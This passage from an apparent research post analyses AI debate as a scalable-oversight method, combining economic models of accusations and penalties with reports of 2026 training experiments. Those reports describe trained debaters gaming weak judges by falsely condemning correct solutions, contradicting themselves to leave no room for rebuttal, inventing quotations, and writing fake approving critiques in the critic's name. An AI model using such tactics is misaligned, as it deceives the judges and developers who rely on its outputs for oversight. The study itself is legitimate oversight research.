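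A judge's average accuracy may also overstate how well the judge will do against debaters who have learned in training which questions the judge gets wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), the paper version of the post, similarly argues that optimisation concentrates the mistakes in AI-written research where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

In the comments on prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner imagined a judge who finds claims with a positive tone probable and claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice chooses the wording, so she can describe the same fact as "97 in 100 patients suffered no harm" or "3 in 100 patients suffered harm". If Bob gives the true probability, the judge may contradict him. If he predicts the judge's reaction, he has to give different figures for the same fact, and Alice wins by pointing out the inconsistency. Her accusation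 is accurate, but the judge's bias caused the inconsistency.

Irving replied that debate is a quick way to get the result of a much larger process, in which people answer every question that might come up. If people's systematic errors would make that result wrong, a debate that reproduces it faithfully will be wrong too. He was particularly worried about people using debate to assess AI safety research, because they like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

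In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving proposes a partial remedy. He assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share, *ε*, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose a set of questions up to that share and replace the judge's answer to any of them with whatever answer he likes.

In effect, the rules let Bob accuse the judge of being wrong about a limited number of questions without proving it, and these accusations always succeed, whether they are true or false. Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any set of that many questions. A case for the drug that depends on how the judge reads one table would fail, but a case based on several trials, each requiring a different kind of judgement, might survive. This again favours arguments that don't depend on any one step, and some correct answers lose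 because nobody can support them that way.

Irving's result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and he wasn't sure how much of it would hold without this. Bob's set would also be far too large to write down, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has seen the question. Cliff decides whether to reject each of the judge's answers, and is reset every time so that he can't adapt to the debate. Developers can estimate how often he rejects answers by giving him a random sample of questions. However, Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to avoid this.

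Another problem is that a judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. A judge might be wrong about 1% of the questions people ordinarily face. But trained debaters could ask strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%, so a low error rate in ordinary life wouldn't make the debates safe. If developers instead measure errors on the questions debaters put to judges, they can see what those questions are, but they still have to assume that judges get most of them right.

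One commenter worried that the rule would make it almost impossible for Alice to win. Questions about a particular drug make up far less than 1% of all questions people face, so Bob could reject every answer that helps her and stay within his limit. The commenter used an analogy to a computer science problem, but wasn't sure how relevant it was.

Another asked how to measure *ε* without known answers to compare with the judge's. One reply was to have larger teams with more time and expertise answer a sample of the questions, and see how often the judge disagrees with them. This can reveal errors that more care would correct, but not errors that the experts share. The other was to raise *ε* until debate stops being useful for the task, then lower it a little. This sets the limit by how much interference debate can tolerate instead of by how often judges are wrong.

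## When a false accusation pays: a model with numbers

Bob chooses his accusations by what he expects to gain from them, so what the judge can check also affects what Bob says. If he loses nothing by making an accusation and the judge can't check it at all, Bob has no reason to care whether it is true.

### Free accusations that nobody can check

Suppose the judge is 60% confident that Alice's argument is fair. An accusation from Bob would lower this to 40%, and silence would raise it to 80%. Bob wants the judge to distrust Alice, so he accuses her whether or not her argument is fair. A judge who realises this should stay at 60%. If silence served Bob equally well, he would be willing to accuse only manipulative arguments, but then the accusation couldn't affect who wins.

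Economists call statements cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making them and nobody can verify them. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker's words are unrelated to the facts and the listener ignores them. In some games, this is the only kind of equilibrium. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives the example of a speaker who always wants the listener to make the same choice. Bob is in this position. He and the judge both want Alice exposed when she is misleading the judge, but he wants her to lose just as much when she isn't.

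Alice's denial doesn't help the judge, because she would deny the accusation whether or not it was true. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, notes that when two speakers want opposite decisions and lose nothing by lying, the listener can't learn anything from them. This applies to claims about both the drug and Alice's honesty. If the judge can't check either, moving the argument from the drug to her honesty neither helps nor hurts.

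But it only protects a judge who understands Bob's motives. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on what words generally mean, from deception, which also depends on how the audience interprets them. If Bob accuses everyone, his accusation against a fair argument is a lie, but it doesn't deceive a judge who expects it, whereas a judge who takes him at his word will reject good answers.

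There are two ways around the result that don't require the judge to check anything. One is to ask Bob a different question. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. Claiming that both are wonderful would be worthless, but the seller earns the same from either sale and so has no reason to lie about which is better. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Bob could similarly tell the judge which of Alice's sentences is the most doubtful, provided that an attack on any of them would hurt her equally. If the judge is prejudiced against percentages, Bob will point to the percentage every time, even if another sentence is more doubtful. Wolitzky warns that this kind of honesty may be fragile, because any small preference can sway a speaker who is indifferent between two statements.

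The other way is to threaten both speakers. The judge asks each of them for the facts, acts on their answer if they agree, and otherwise makes a decision they both hate. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders", and it gives neither speaker a reason to lie if the other is honest. But it can't work in a zero-sum debate, where any decision that hurts Bob helps Alice. It would need a format like the one Elasky and colleagues used, in which both debaters can lose. Even then, it wouldn't stop two copies of one model from agreeing on a lie.

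### When debaters have evidence

The conflict that makes cheap talk useless can help once the debaters have evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that when interested parties can back up what they say, competition between them isn't generally enough to bring out all the relevant facts if the decision maker is naive or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need to know the subject or see through the parties' strategies. This is among the closest results in economics to a case for debate before a weak judge.

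The parties may not need to be able to prove much. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) studies speakers who take turns and can prove only some of their claims. If the decision maker knows that the speakers want different decisions, surprisingly little proof is enough to reach the right conclusion, because someone will always want to correct a mistaken one.

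For example, the judge could accept whatever Alice says about the trial unless Bob produces a verified line from the report that contradicts it. If she says that the risk fell from 30% to 15%, and it did, he has nothing to produce. If she says that it fell from 60% to 15%, he quotes the real figures. The judge doesn't need to know any medicine, and Bob needs only one line for each false claim that Alice might make, not a proof of the right answer.

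The same rule lets Alice refute a false accusation about her figures, but not one about her intentions. Speakers in these models also know the facts. *Language and Economics* (Lipman, 2002) describes a version that leaves out obfuscated arguments because both debaters know the true state of the world.

Most accusations can't be proved but carry some penalty if false, and economists have studied this middle ground too. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a speaker who can say anything but faces a larger penalty for a bigger lie. The penalty might come from audits, the work of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. The speaker still nearly always exaggerates. The listener expects this and would discount even the truth, so an honest speaker would be worse off.

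Suppose Bob rates the faults in Alice's argument from 0 to 10, and judges expect critics to add about 2. If he honestly reports a 3, the judge takes it to mean 1, so he has to say 5 to convey a 3. He reports faults of 8, 9 and 10 all as 10, so the judge can't tell a serious distortion from an outrageous one. In Kartik's model, this crowding at the top gets worse as speakers lose less by lying, and they come close to telling the truth when they would lose a great deal.

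Vaccari adds a second speaker who wants the opposite decision. Each speaker sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the listener sometimes makes the wrong choice. In some equilibria the listener always chooses correctly, but these depend on the listener believing that a speaker who departs from the expected report did so against his own interest. When the two speakers are evenly matched, the listener does best to follow whichever one makes the more extreme claim, because in the model a speaker loses less by exaggerating the truth than by reversing it, so the speaker with the truth on his side can make the more extreme claim. A judge who follows this rule when speakers can exaggerate without penalty learns nothing from which claim is more extreme.

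### Judging what a debater leaves out

A judge can sometimes detect selective evidence without any accusation. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, asked students to imagine arguing about a band. A friend praises the musician on the far left, and the student can reply that either the second or the fourth musician from the left was terrible. About 66% thought naming the second was more persuasive, presumably because skipping to the fourth suggests that the musicians in between were good.

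Glazer and Rubinstein show that this habit can be rational. Put in terms of the drug, their model has five trials, each equally likely to favour the drug or not, and the right decision follows the majority. Alice and Bob know all the results, but each can cite only one and can't misreport it. The judge decides in advance which replies count. If Alice cites trial 1, Bob has to answer with trial 2. He can answer trial 2 with 3 or 5, trial 3 with 4, trial 4 with 2 or 5, and trial 5 with 1 or 4. If he can't give one of these replies, he loses.

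This rule gives the wrong decision in only three of the 32 possible sets of results. In one of them, trials 1 and 2 favour the drug and the rest don't, so Alice wins by citing trial 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better when each debater may cite one trial. Alice can still cherry-pick, but it helps her less because her choice determines what Bob has to produce, and he never has to accuse her of anything.

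The best rule is admittedly too odd to explain in ordinary language. A simpler one, which requires Bob to reply with a neighbouring trial, results in five mistakes. Both rules also depend on debaters being unable to misreport a result, which a developer would have to guarantee some other way.

### A penalty for accusations that fail

Now suppose the judge can assess accusations, though not very well, and Bob is penalized when one fails. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

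Bob knows whether Alice's argument is manipulative, and he can accuse her of manipulation either way. The judge upholds a true accusation with probability *t* (the hit rate) and a false one with probability *f* (the false-alarm rate). Bob gains *g* points if the judge upholds his accusation and loses *c* points if the judge rejects it. (This *c* is unrelated to the *c* in the earlier formula for the judge's accuracy.) If he doesn't accuse her, he gets 0.

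On average, a true accusation earns him *tg* − (1 − *t*)*c*, and a false one earns him *fg* − (1 − *f*)*c*. The penalty should make the first amount positive and the second negative. Rearranging gives the condition

*f*/(1 − *f*) < *c*/*g* < *t*/(1 − *t*)

The left side is the odds that a false accusation succeeds, and the right side is the odds that a true one succeeds. The ratio of the penalty to the gain has to lie between them.

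If the judge upholds 70% of true accusations and 40% of false ones, *c*/*g* has to be between 0.67 and 2.33. With *g* set to 1 point, Bob's average score is:

| Cost of a rejected accusation | True accusation | False accusation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −1.40 |

A penalty of 0.5 reduces Bob's gain from lying but doesn't stop him. A penalty of 3 stops him from lying, but also from reporting real manipulation. Demski's rule, under which a debater gains 1 point or loses 2, would work for this judge.

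If *t* and *f* are equal, any penalty that deters false accusations also deters true ones. A judge who hears that "halves the risk" is misleading but can't see the trial report is in this position. But the judge doesn't have to be good at recognising manipulation. If the judge upholds only 20% of true accusations and 5% of false ones, a penalty between about 0.05 and 0.25 of the gain deters false accusations without deterring true ones. A larger penalty would also silence honest critics, because the judge rejects most of their accusations.

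### What Bob could win without accusing anyone

The model gives silence the same value whether or not Alice's argument is fair. In a real debate, Bob could argue about the drug instead, and he'll usually do better at that when Alice's argument is bad.

Suppose Bob gets 1 point for winning the debate and 0 for losing, with no separate penalties, and the judge's ruling on an accusation decides the debate. If Alice is right and argues fairly, Bob has a 10% chance of winning by arguing about the drug and a 40% chance if he falsely accuses her of manipulation. If Alice is manipulating the judge because her answer is weak, Bob might have a 60% chance by arguing about the drug and a 70% chance if he accuses her. A false accusation therefore raises his chance of winning by 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for a true one.

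Adding a penalty for rejected accusations doesn't fix this. The penalty would have to exceed 0.5 points to make the false accusation a worse choice than arguing about the drug, but anything above 0.33 already does the same to the true accusation. Any penalty large enough to deter the liar therefore also deters the honest debater, even though the judge upholds far more true accusations than false ones.

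A developer might accept a penalty that deters both. Bob would then argue about the drug, where he still has a 60% chance of beating a manipulative Alice. His chance would be lower if the manipulation hid the facts he needed to win.

### A judge who reasons about Bob's motives

In the simpler model, *t* = 70%, *f* = 40% and the penalty equals the gain. Bob gains on average only from true accusations, so he makes only those. But a judge who works this out knows that every accusation is true, including those that look false, and should uphold them all. A false accusation then always succeeds, so Bob again has a reason to lie.

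The penalty keeps working only if the judge commits to a rule and follows it even when it seems wrong. The judge must decide each accusation by how well the evidence supports it and ignore the fact that Bob was willing to make it. This means rejecting 30% of accusations while knowing they're true. Wolitzky points out that the listener in a cheap-talk game can't commit to a rule like this, and that a listener who can commit can achieve more.

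Glazer and Rubinstein raise the same issue for their rules about which replies count. The listener may choose the best rule before the debate and then not want to follow it after hearing the arguments. Their three-mistake rule happens to avoid this problem, because if the debaters expect it, the listener never gains by breaking it. But the same game has another equilibrium, in which everyone behaves sensibly given what the others do and the listener makes seven mistakes. A listener who can announce the three-mistake rule and be bound by it doesn't have to rely on the debaters expecting it on their own.

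The penalty rule fails this test, so it matters what happens when the judge isn't bound. Suppose the judge upholds any accusation that is more likely true than not. Of 1,000 arguments, 300 are manipulative and 700 are fair. Bob accuses all 300 manipulative ones, which benefits him, and some of the fair ones.

If he accuses only a few fair arguments, the judge upholds everything, so he gains by accusing more. If he accuses too many, the judge starts rejecting every accusation that looks false. False accusations then succeed only 40% of the time and lose him points, so he cuts back. The balance is at 150 false accusations, for these reasons:

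1. Of the 300 true accusations, 210 look true to the judge and 90 look false.
2. Of the 150 false accusations, 60 look true and 90 look false.
3. The judge upholds everything that looks true, because 210 of those 270 accusations are true.
4. Those that look false are equally likely to be true or false, so the judge has no reason to prefer either ruling. It upholds one in six of them, which adds 15 true accusations and 15 false ones.
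5. In total, the judge upholds 75 of the 150 false accusations. With the penalty equal to the gain, Bob breaks even on them and has no reason to make more or fewer.

So Bob accuses about 21% of fair arguments, and a third of his accusations are false. The table compares this case with one where the judge must go by appearances, and with one where there is no penalty. An argument counts as misjudged if it is manipulative and the judge accepts it as fair, or if it is fair and the judge rejects it as manipulative.

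| Out of 1,000 arguments | No penalty, judge goes by appearances | No penalty, judge considers Bob's motives | Penalty, judge considers Bob's motives | Penalty, judge bound to go by appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair arguments Bob accuses | 700 | 700 | 150 | 0 |
| Manipulative arguments caught | 210 | 0 | 225 | 210 |
| Fair arguments condemned | 280 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Arguments misjudged | 370 | 300 | 150 | 90 |

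Without a penalty, Bob accuses everyone. Of the accusations that look true, 210 are true and 280 are false, so a judge who considers Bob's motives rejects them all. The accusations are useless to this judge, even though the judge can tell true ones from false ones better than chance. A judge who accepts every accusation that looks true would do better to ignore all accusations.

With a penalty, the unbound judge makes half as many mistakes as a judge who ignores accusations, and the bound judge makes fewer still. The bound judge catches slightly less manipulation than the unbound judge, but it never condemns a fair argument because Bob never accuses one of manipulation.

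A harsher penalty reduces neither Bob's false accusations nor the unbound judge's errors. If the penalty is twice the gain, Bob still accuses 150 fair arguments, because at that number the judge does equally well by upholding or rejecting accusations that look false. The judge now upholds more of those accusations, knowing that Bob is taking a bigger risk. It catches 250 manipulative arguments instead of 225 but condemns 100 fair ones instead of 75, so it still misjudges 150 arguments in total.

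It may be easier to hold an AI judge to a rule than a person. A developer can instruct the judge to consider only the evidence for each accusation, and freeze it before training the debaters. But if the developer keeps training the judge for accuracy, the judge may learn that accusations are usually true and start upholding all of them. Bob would then have no reason to be honest, even though each update to the judge would have looked justified on past debates.

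### How training can close the gap

So far, *f* has been fixed at 40%, but training can raise it even if Bob never gets better at lying. Suppose he makes two kinds of false accusation. Two thirds are vague complaints, which the judge upholds 30% of the time, and one third include a specific invented detail, which the judge upholds 60% of the time. The average is 40%. With the penalty equal to the gain, the vague complaints lose 0.4 points each on average, and the detailed ones gain 0.2. Training therefore shifts Bob toward the detailed ones, until they make up nearly all of his false accusations and *f*, the false-alarm rate, has risen to nearly 60%.

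A developer who measured 40% at the start would have chosen a penalty that looked safe but was too small. The penalty has to be large enough to deter even the most convincing false accusation Bob might discover, and the developer may not know what that is.

This mistake hurts the bound judge more. At a false-alarm rate of 60%, Bob gains from false accusations, so he accuses all 700 fair arguments. The judge condemns 420 of them and misses 90 manipulative ones, making 510 mistakes in total. With the unbound judge, Bob accuses half of the fair arguments, and the judge starts to reject some accusations that look true. The unbound judge makes 300 mistakes, the same number as if it had never heard an accusation. Binding the judge is therefore a good idea only if someone keeps measuring *f* and adjusts the penalty.

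A penalty of twice the gain would still deter Bob, but the range of penalties that work has narrowed from 0.67–2.33 times the gain to 1.5–2.33. If *f* reached 70%, no penalty would work. Training may also make true accusations more convincing, which would widen the range. If *t* rose to 90% and *f* to 80%, the penalty would have to be between 4 and 9 times the gain.

Whether *f* catches up with *t* depends on how much of a true accusation Bob can imitate. He can copy its confident tone, technical vocabulary and length, so if these persuade the judge, practice at making true accusations also teaches him to make false ones. If the judge upholds accusations only when they come with a verified quotation, most of the gap between *t* and *f* should survive training, because an invented quotation would fail verification, although Bob can still quote out of context.

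Alice is learning too. She can lower *f* by finding out which replies expose a false accusation or, if the debate ends with Bob's critique, by answering likely accusations in advance.

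## What AI debaters do when they are trained or asked to win

Two groups trained AI debaters in 2026, and in both experiments Bob learned to attack correct answers. In one, the judge believed him more and more often. In the other, a limit on the length of his critiques kept the verdicts fairly reliable, and Alice reached better answers than she did without him.

### A judge that came to reject correct answers

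The judge became unreliable in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and they argued about the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. During training, the judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta, or Qwen itself. In the shorter format, one debater, Alice, proposed a solution and the other, Bob, criticised it. The longer format added a reply from Alice and a final turn for Bob. For comparison, the researchers also trained Alice alone, once by rewarding her for convincing the judge and once by rewarding her for matching the known answers.

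Alice's accuracy on problems kept out of training rose in every run. With the Llama judge, it rose more when she faced Bob than when she only had to convince the judge, though less than when the group rewarded correct answers. With the Qwen judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones almost perfectly at the start.

Meanwhile, in the longer format with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

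The group measured this decline by comparing the verdicts with the known answers, then read transcripts to find the cause. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, insisting, for example, that it was incomplete and fell short of a proof. In the longer format, he also learned to agree with Alice in his first critique, which left her nothing to rebut, and then call her solution incorrect in his final turn, when she could no longer reply.

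In principle, a judge can easily notice that Bob has contradicted himself without knowing any mathematics. This only helps Alice if the judge looks for contradictions, and the Llama judge apparently didn't.

The group had two explanations for Bob's behaviour. He gained only by persuading the judge to reject Alice's solution, so he had no reason to be honest when it was correct. He also spoke last in both formats. Both explanations are plausible, and the group expected other models to behave similarly under the same rules. But they hadn't yet changed Bob's reward or the speaking order separately, so they couldn't say how much each contributed.

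The group was cautious about the results for Alice. They ran each version of the training only once, with a single random seed, and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for training Alice alone. They also limited each turn to 768 tokens, or fewer than 600 words of ordinary text. Kenton and colleagues think the group had to weaken the model this way because it could already solve most of the problems. Some of Alice's improvement might therefore come from learning to fit a solution into the limit, which would help explain why she improved in every run. The result for Bob is less doubtful because the group saw the same tactics with both judges.

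### Better answers with a cap on critiques

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder problems. They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. Alice started slightly below this rate and soon exceeded it.

| Alice's reward in training | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
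| Judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Matching the true answer | 77.3% |

Training on true answers beat training against the judge alone by 4.7 points, and debate recovered 2.1 of those points, or about 45%. This percentage is uncertain because both differences are small and the result for true answers comes from one run. If that run had peaked a point higher, debate would have recovered about 37%. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without a critic and four with one, and put the probability that debate really had the higher peak at 99.87%. They acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

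The researchers care more about what happened after the peak, when Alice's accuracy fell without Bob but held steady with him. They measured the judge's performance by the correlation between its verdicts and the true answers, which is zero if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones. This correlation fell steadily during training without Bob, but stayed stable for much longer with him.

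Without Bob, Alice manipulated the judge in the ordinary sense. She started writing approving comments in the names of the judge and an imaginary Bob. About 90% of her solutions included such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one transcript, she has to work out the number of orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. She answers 128, then has "Bob" report that he can't find any flaws. The answer is wrong, but the judge accepted it. The judge's explanations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial.

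With a real opponent, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but she didn't develop this habit of inventing Bob's critique. Kenton and colleagues don't fully understand why. The real Bob may have made the trick useless without accusing her of it, since a judge who can read his actual critique has no reason to believe her invented one.

However, Kenton and colleagues had to limit Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalize him for exceeding the limit. He could still reason in private for as long as he liked. In preliminary runs without the limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. In their post about the experiment, they add that accuracy then collapsed, as one would expect when Bob wins whether or not Alice is right.

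Bob was still dishonest under the limit. He learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the wording of a problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. At 150 words, he became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. The post describes him writing in capitals and demanding that the judge rule against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

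A word limit also restricts true accusations. If Alice has made a subtle error, Bob may need more than 150 words to explain it, but he can call her solution catastrophic in one sentence. Kenton and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and want to find a way to balance the debate that lets Bob explain the error.

The researchers matched versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training to see how long each kept improving. Against the same Alice, later versions of Bob won more often until about a quarter of the way through training, then showed no consistent improvement. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through. So with the limit in place, Bob's ability to win against correct answers probably didn't keep growing, although a longer run or a cleverer model might produce new ways to win.

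Other evidence suggests that once Bob finds a trick, he'll be able to reuse it. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice alone on a fifth of the problems, her ability to please the judge carried over to new problems much better than her ability to solve them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If this is also true of critics, a false accusation that works on one solution should work on many others.

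### A judge who doesn't check

The two experiments used different models, problems, judges and limits, so comparing them can't show why one judge did better. Kenton and colleagues' runs with a weakened judge, whose replies had to stay under 50 words, provide a more controlled comparison.

The verdicts became unreliable much sooner, and this was where Bob invented quotations and misreadings. Almost all his valid critiques were about his opponent's copying errors. Kenton and colleagues learned this from the transcripts and don't report how often he made things up.

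These accusations should be among the easiest to check. Unlike a judge who can't see the trial report, this one had the problem and Alice's whole solution, so it could have looked for the words Bob claimed to be quoting, but Bob still swayed it easily. The ability to check an accusation protects Alice only if the judge uses it, and a judge limited to 50 words has little room to do so. Developers who rely on accusations being easy to check may therefore need to make the judge check them or have a program do so, as Khan and colleagues did with quotations.

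Kenton and colleagues also tested whether Bob could do better if they rewarded him for telling the truth. They trained him against a fixed Alice, using the true answers. When he only had to classify her solutions as correct or incorrect, he learned to do it reasonably well, but he improved only slowly when he had to convince the judge of the true verdict.

The judge may have been too inconsistent to give him a clear signal, or too resistant to changing its verdict. Either would hurt honest critics, because the penalties in the earlier model work only if true accusations succeed more often than false ones. Training will narrow this difference if honest critics learn to persuade the judge more slowly than dishonest critics learn to exploit its mistakes. The experiment doesn't establish that this happens, since its rewards aren't comparable with those in the main debates.

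### Judges who follow the critic

A critic can mislead a judge without lying. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report experiments in which they trained no models and the critic was free to agree with the proposer. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, on programming, logic and mathematics problems. They compared the judge's verdicts after these debates with its verdicts after a single model proposed an answer and explained it.

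Debate clearly helped in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects. The largest gain was in programming, where the bigger of two Qwen pairs improved by 14.3 points in balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. Each point of balanced accuracy widens the acceptance gap by two points, so the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs grew by almost 29 points. If a developer trained Alice on these verdicts, she would get a much clearer signal.

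Almost all of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. They didn't reject correct ones any more often than before, which is very different from what happened with the critic trained to attack everything. The difference could be due to the rule that lets the critic agree, but it could equally be due to the lack of training, since these critics hadn't had thousands of chances to find out what fools the judge.

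The judges were much less reliable when the critic made an honest mistake. Elasky and colleagues measured reliability by recall, the share of cases of a given kind that a judge classifies correctly.

| Debaters and judge | Judge's recall when the critic is right | Judge's recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
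| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

Part of the drop is probably due to question difficulty. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, and judges would do worse on those even without a critic. The debaters and judge also came from the same family of models, so they may share blind spots. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think the judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, although they were instructed to verify the solution themselves. The weakest judges summarised the arguments instead of testing them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they tried to check something.

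These figures also combine cases where the critic wrongly attacked a correct answer with cases where it wrongly endorsed a bad one, so they aren't false-alarm rates. A judge may believe one kind of mistake more readily than the other.

In the comments, Julian Michael, first author on *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, objected that this was hardly debate. He thought it was closer to a grader with extra help, since the two sides weren't in conflict, and he wanted to see the adversarial version tested for scalable oversight. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their critic isn't adversarial and said they hoped to train debaters under both kinds of rules.

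Michael also worried that their main statistic would favour debate even if the judges were guessing, because it is higher for a judge who accepts and rejects answers in more equal proportions. They recalculated the programming result for judges who guessed at random but accepted answers at the same rates as the real ones. Debate then led by only about one point, compared with about 14 points for the real judges. The improvement is therefore genuine, although it is better evidence about honest advisers than about debaters who want to win.

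### A wrong number in a good cause

Judges can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Arcadia Alignment published an example from its simulated training, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of every solution. The judge, a weaker Qwen model, gave a one-word verdict, and the researchers used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the score.

One solution was a program that calculates how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For three points in a row, starting from the middle, the program gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. The first move always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more moves on average.

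In one critique, the AI calculated 6 for this case, concluded that the program had matched the right answer by accident, and still called the formula wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In another critique, the AI calculated 4 and wrote that this counterexample "definitively breaks the formula". The judge gave the program almost no chance of being correct.

Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The program does fail in this case, but the critic's figure is also wrong. The judge was persuaded by a confident miscalculation that happened to support the right conclusion, and favouring the most damaging critiques would select for more miscalculations like it. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the judge would have resisted the same miscalculation if the program had been correct. A rebuttal would have helped Alice little,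 because correcting Bob's 4 would have meant admitting that the answer was 5, not 6.

In another programming debate, the critic tried to find an input that would make Alice's search method fail. It should have compared costs of 18, 17, 16 and 15, but it wrote 18, 12, 10 and 15. It then admitted that her method worked on this input and claimed that some larger example would break it. This is the vague accusation that an error must exist somewhere, with invented arithmetic that makes it look specific.

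These are single transcripts, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen, but they help explain why favouring the harshest critiques didn't measurably improve Alice's accuracy. On the five questions where it seemed to help, the chosen critics were better at calculating counterexamples. On a question where critics couldn't calculate them, it made her less accurate. Optimising Bob makes his accusations more accurate only if accuracy is his easiest way to become more persuasive.

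A follow-up by one of the researchers suggests that several critiques help mainly because averaging the judge's scores reduces the effect of any one critique. Picking the most damaging critiques added little more, except in programming debates where Alice could reply. Collecting several ordinary critiques therefore seems better than training one exceptionally persuasive critic, at least for questions like these. Arcadia Alignment's main results cover only 28 questions, and its researchers point out that choosing among existing critiques can't reveal tactics that a model would discover only through real training.

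### Who gets the last word

If Bob wins with false accusations because Alice can't answer them, letting her reply should help. Several of these experiments added a reply, with mixed results.

| Experiment | Who speaks last | Effect of adding a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, normal judge | Alice | No advantage in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Alice | More reliable verdicts and more accurate answers |
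| Arcadia Alignment, programming and grid puzzles | Alice | More accurate answers |
| Arcadia Alignment, formal proofs | Alice | Less accurate answers, though Alice wins more often |
| Elasky and colleagues | Both reply at once | Little or no benefit |

The strongest support for the optimistic case comes from the weakened judge. When Alice could reply, training with this judge brought her to almost the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and no reply. The weakened judge also appeared to pay more attention to the mathematics again, though Kenton and colleagues base this on reading transcripts. They had expected a reply to matter more for a judge who couldn't solve the problems alone, and it did. The normal judge already resisted most of Bob's tactics, so a reply could help less.

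The results on formal proofs show the opposite danger. Alice had to write these proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but the judge could not run the check and had to decide by reading whether the proof would pass. When Alice could answer Bob, she won more debates, but her selected proofs were correct less often. Being able to reply lets an honest Alice refute a false accusation, but it also lets a dishonest Alice persuade the judge to dismiss a true one.

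A longer debate also gives the models more room to think, which could explain some of the benefit. Arcadia Alignment tested this by giving Alice as much extra reasoning space as the full debate would have used. Debate still did better on the programming questions and grid puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on the formal proofs.

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, replies made almost no difference. For example, the combined accuracy score for the Gemini pair on logic puzzles was 0.906 with replies and 0.896 without, and the score for the larger Qwen pair on mathematics was slightly lower with replies (0.690 compared with 0.709). Alice and Bob wrote each round of replies at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's reply in that round. The critic had also already given its honest opinion in its opening speech and had no incentive to save an attack for later.

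A reply seems to help most when Bob is bluffing, the judge is too weak to notice, and Alice can point to something the judge will then check. The back-and-forth in the Qwen training experiment also gave Alice a reply, but Bob spoke after her and could wait until she had used it.

### What the older experiments can add

Experiments before 2025 mostly tested whether a judge could pick the right answer after reading a debate. Kenton and colleagues describe the results as mixed. In the earliest studies with human debaters and judges, debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve accuracy on questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* later found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues got positive results from AI debaters when the judge couldn't read the text. *On scalable oversight with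 weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also tested judges who had the same information as the debaters, and its results were less consistent.

These studies are poor evidence on whether a false accuser ruins training. Most of them didn't train the debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did, but they gave each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. A debater trained this way can become more persuasive but can't learn to choose a better answer, which is the benefit that would justify tolerating Bob's lies.

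They do show that debaters can evade criticism without being trained to, as people did in the physics debate about the iceberg. AI critics have also invented flaws in summaries and code when nobody was rewarding them for beating an opponent. Training strengthens these habits, which people and models already have.

### From bad critiques to accusations of manipulation

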